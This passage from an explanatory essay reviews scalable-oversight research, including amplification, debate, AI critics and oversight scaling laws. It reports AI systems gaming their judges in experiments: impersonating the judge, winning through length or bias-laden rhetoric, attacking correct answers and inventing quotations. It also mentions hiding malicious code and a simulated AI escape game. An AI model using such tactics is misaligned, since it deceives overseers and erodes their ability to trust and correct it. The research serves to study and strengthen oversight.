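This matters more when the search is larger. Suppose one possible answer in a million would trick Amp(M) into giving it the top rating. If H compares 12 randomly chosen drafts, the chance that at least one is a trick is about 0.001%, but if her helpers compare a million, the chance is 63%.

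In comments on the essay, Wei Dai and Rohin Shah objected that copying the winner of such a search is not really imitation. Shah called it a form of reinforcement learning that combines random search with copying. In their view, an imitator should reproduce whatever Amp(M) answers, so if H searches only a little, M will learn to answer like someone who searches only a little. William_S replied that developers could tell H to limit her searches, but they would first have to find out which searches are safe, and the limits might make the system less capable.

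Imitative amplification is therefore safer only to the extent that developers restrict what H does. They can restrict approval-based amplification too, for example by accepting only answers that quote directly from a human-written text. William_S was most optimistic about the capabilities of systems that combine imitation and approval, but still thought pure imitation was useful for reasoning about safety.

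### Longer rewards and opposing helpers

Recursive reward modelling is related to these methods. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, the 2018 paper that proposed it, builds on reward models like those used in RLHF. Agents trained with these models help the user evaluate the next agent. Hubinger shows that this is the same loop as in the other methods, with reward modelling in place of copying or rating. The rewards can extend over many steps, so an agent can learn long-term strategies, but also the multi-step hacks that MONA is meant to prevent.

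In debate, one copy of a model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides who wins. This can help with errors that are hard to find. If one of the 1,024 small answers behind a recommendation is wrong, H may never look at it, but an opponent that has found the mistake can point it out to her. Debate favours the truth only if true answers are easier to defend. Hubinger warns that this may not hold when the true answer has more parts, because each part gives the opponent something to attack.

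### Book summaries and code critics

OpenAI tried an early version of assisted judging on whole novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues used models trained on small parts of the task to help people give feedback on larger parts. GPT-3 first summarised short sections of a book and then summarised the summaries (OpenAI, *Summarizing books with human feedback*, 2021).

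Suppose a 100,000-word novel has 50 sections, each with a 200-word summary. Those 10,000 words might reduce to five summaries totaling 1,000 words, and those five to one final summary. A person can then judge the final summary by reading 1,000 words instead of the whole novel.

Wu and colleagues collected both demonstrations and comparisons. Splitting the task makes both cheaper to collect, because a person can write or judge a summary of 1,000 words much faster than a summary of a novel. However, the person judging the final summary sees only what the earlier summaries kept. If one of them leaves out a clue, such as the butler's visit to the chemist, the judge may not notice that the final summary fails to identify the murderer.

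Three years later, OpenAI used RLHF to train critics that point out problems in code written by AI (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). According to Maginative's *OpenAI Unveils CriticGPT*, trainers inserted errors into ChatGPT's code by hand and wrote feedback as if they had just discovered them, which gave the critic demonstrations to learn from.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that, on code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred critiques written by critic models to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid reviewers. People who reviewed code with help from the critic did better than unaided people 60% of the time, and they invented fewer problems than the critic did alone. But Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that adding a person did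 not raise performance above the AI's own.

### Evidence helps more than a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a way to get more from combining human judges with AI. The task was to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, for which they already had high-quality labels. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as a measure of confidence.

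The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave raters different parts of the AI's work on the difficult sentences. The table shows how often individual raters were right, depending on whether the AI's own verdict was correct:

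| What the rater saw | AI's verdict correct | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict tended to follow it even when it was wrong. Those who saw only the evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. A bare verdict gives the overseer a conclusion without a reason she can check, which is also the weakness of the prediction market in the discussion of MONA. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when evidence-assisted raters judged the difficult sentences.

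The benefit did not last into a later round, when the raters had more practice and their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. An assistant that helps a novice can therefore make the same person less accurate a few months later, so developers would have to keep testing whether the help still works.

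### Debates before human judges

Jain and colleagues also showed some raters two opposing AI arguments about each sentence. This neither helped nor misled them, and the researchers suspect that many raters ignored the arguments. Other experiments found that debate helps people. Most of them compared it with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 study with 448 sessions of each kind, people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after debate than after consultancy, and debate caused fewer harmful changes of mind.

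Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on scientific topics that few of them knew about, such as mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but did not improve after consultancy.

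Guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6% is still a weak signal to train on. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence or a similar measure, might help, and the best voting method reached 65.3%. Discussion among judges was less reliable. In groups of similar AI judges, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the correct minority had been more confident. This pattern reversed in diverse groups.

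AI judges gained less from debate than people did. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The AI judges started with far more knowledge than the human judges, so they had fewer errors for debate to correct.

A debater can also win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. This moved judgements towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whichever side was right. The study was too small to show which techniques worked.

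Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect than they measured. But reinforcement learning selects in a similar way, because it reinforces whatever persuades the judge.

### Training against a critic

Most of these experiments measure whether help improves a judge's verdicts on arguments that already exist. A harder test is whether the judge stays reliable while a model trains on its verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this with competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged solutions written by a stronger model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

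In the debate version, the stronger model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, its writer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training improved both roles, so the critic helping the judge became more capable along with the model being judged, as in iterated amplification.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
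|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and a perfect check. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak later in training with a critic, but fell without one even as rewards kept rising. Less than a third of the way through training without a critic, about 90% of solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's reviews also gradually shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Stable accuracy matters most for tasks where nobody can measure accuracy, because developers then don't know when to stop training.

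Before the experiment, the model had learned from demonstrations and was slightly less accurate than its judge. Training on the judge's verdicts made it much more accurate than the judge but also taught it to impersonate a judge. Further demonstrations would not have rewarded the impersonation, though the experiment did not test how much mathematics the model would have learned from them.

The critic found ways to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers impose limits like this. The critic also learned to attack nearly all correct solutions, even when its prompt told it to confirm them, because it earned points only when the judge rejected a solution.

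When the critic faced a weaker judge that could not reason before answering, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the writer had misread the problem. Letting the writer reply raised accuracy nearly to the level reached with the standard judge and a critic.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when adding a critic helps a judge. They tested five pairs of models, without training them, on programming problems and visual puzzles. Debate made the judge's verdicts clearly more accurate in three pairs, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had the critic's claims and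 mostly summarised them.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in that study, so a single critique may be enough for a judge who checks it. The rebuttals in the mathematics experiment helped a judge who was easily bluffed and faced a critic that had learned to bluff in training. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule.

### What the loop needs

Iterated amplification depends on tasks that H can split into parts and put back together. Even then, errors add up. If a recommendation rests on 16 answers that are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 16 are right is only 44%. H therefore has to notice wrong answers, or combine the answers in a way that still works when a few are wrong. Some tasks also don't split well, such as judging a novel in which a remark in chapter two becomes important 300 pages later.

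The helpers must also make different mistakes from the model they help to judge. This is difficult when they are copies of it, because a copy may overlook an error for the same reason that the original made it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a 2026 study of AI judges, measured how strongly errors correlated between judges based on the same model, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. For Qwen3 models the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 on one test, and for MiniMax models it was about 0.7.

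In the earlier example of five experts who are each right 70% of the time, taking the majority answer helped because their errors were independent. If the correlation between their errors is 0.95, the study's prediction formula implies that the majority is also right about 70% of the time, so the other four experts add almost nothing. Mixing models from different developers did not make the errors independent either. Rewarding one copy for attacking another's work gives it a reason to look for errors, but it can only report those it can recognise.

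Judging also has to stay easier than doing the task. In the mathematics experiment, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. A judge that found a flaw in the reasoning might still have had to solve the whole problem to see whether the answer was right. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models became better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise, so progress in AI doesn't necessarily make judging easier.

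Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure whether overseers or their opponents benefit more from greater ability. They had language models of varying ability play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and scored the models' general ability with Elo ratings, as in chess. In debates on one set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In a game about malicious code hidden in a program, the side hiding the code gained more from greater ability than the side looking for it.

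They then calculated how well a chain of overseers would do, in which each model that passes inspection becomes the overseer of a slightly stronger one. Small steps make each inspection easier, but every inspection has to succeed. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer, a gap at which the stronger of two chess players would win about ten games in 11, the best chains had these estimated chances of success:

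| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Finding malicious code | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated AI from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

The games are simple, and the opponents misbehaved because they were prompted to, so these figures are not forecasts for real systems. The debate figure is also less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random succeeds 50% of the time.
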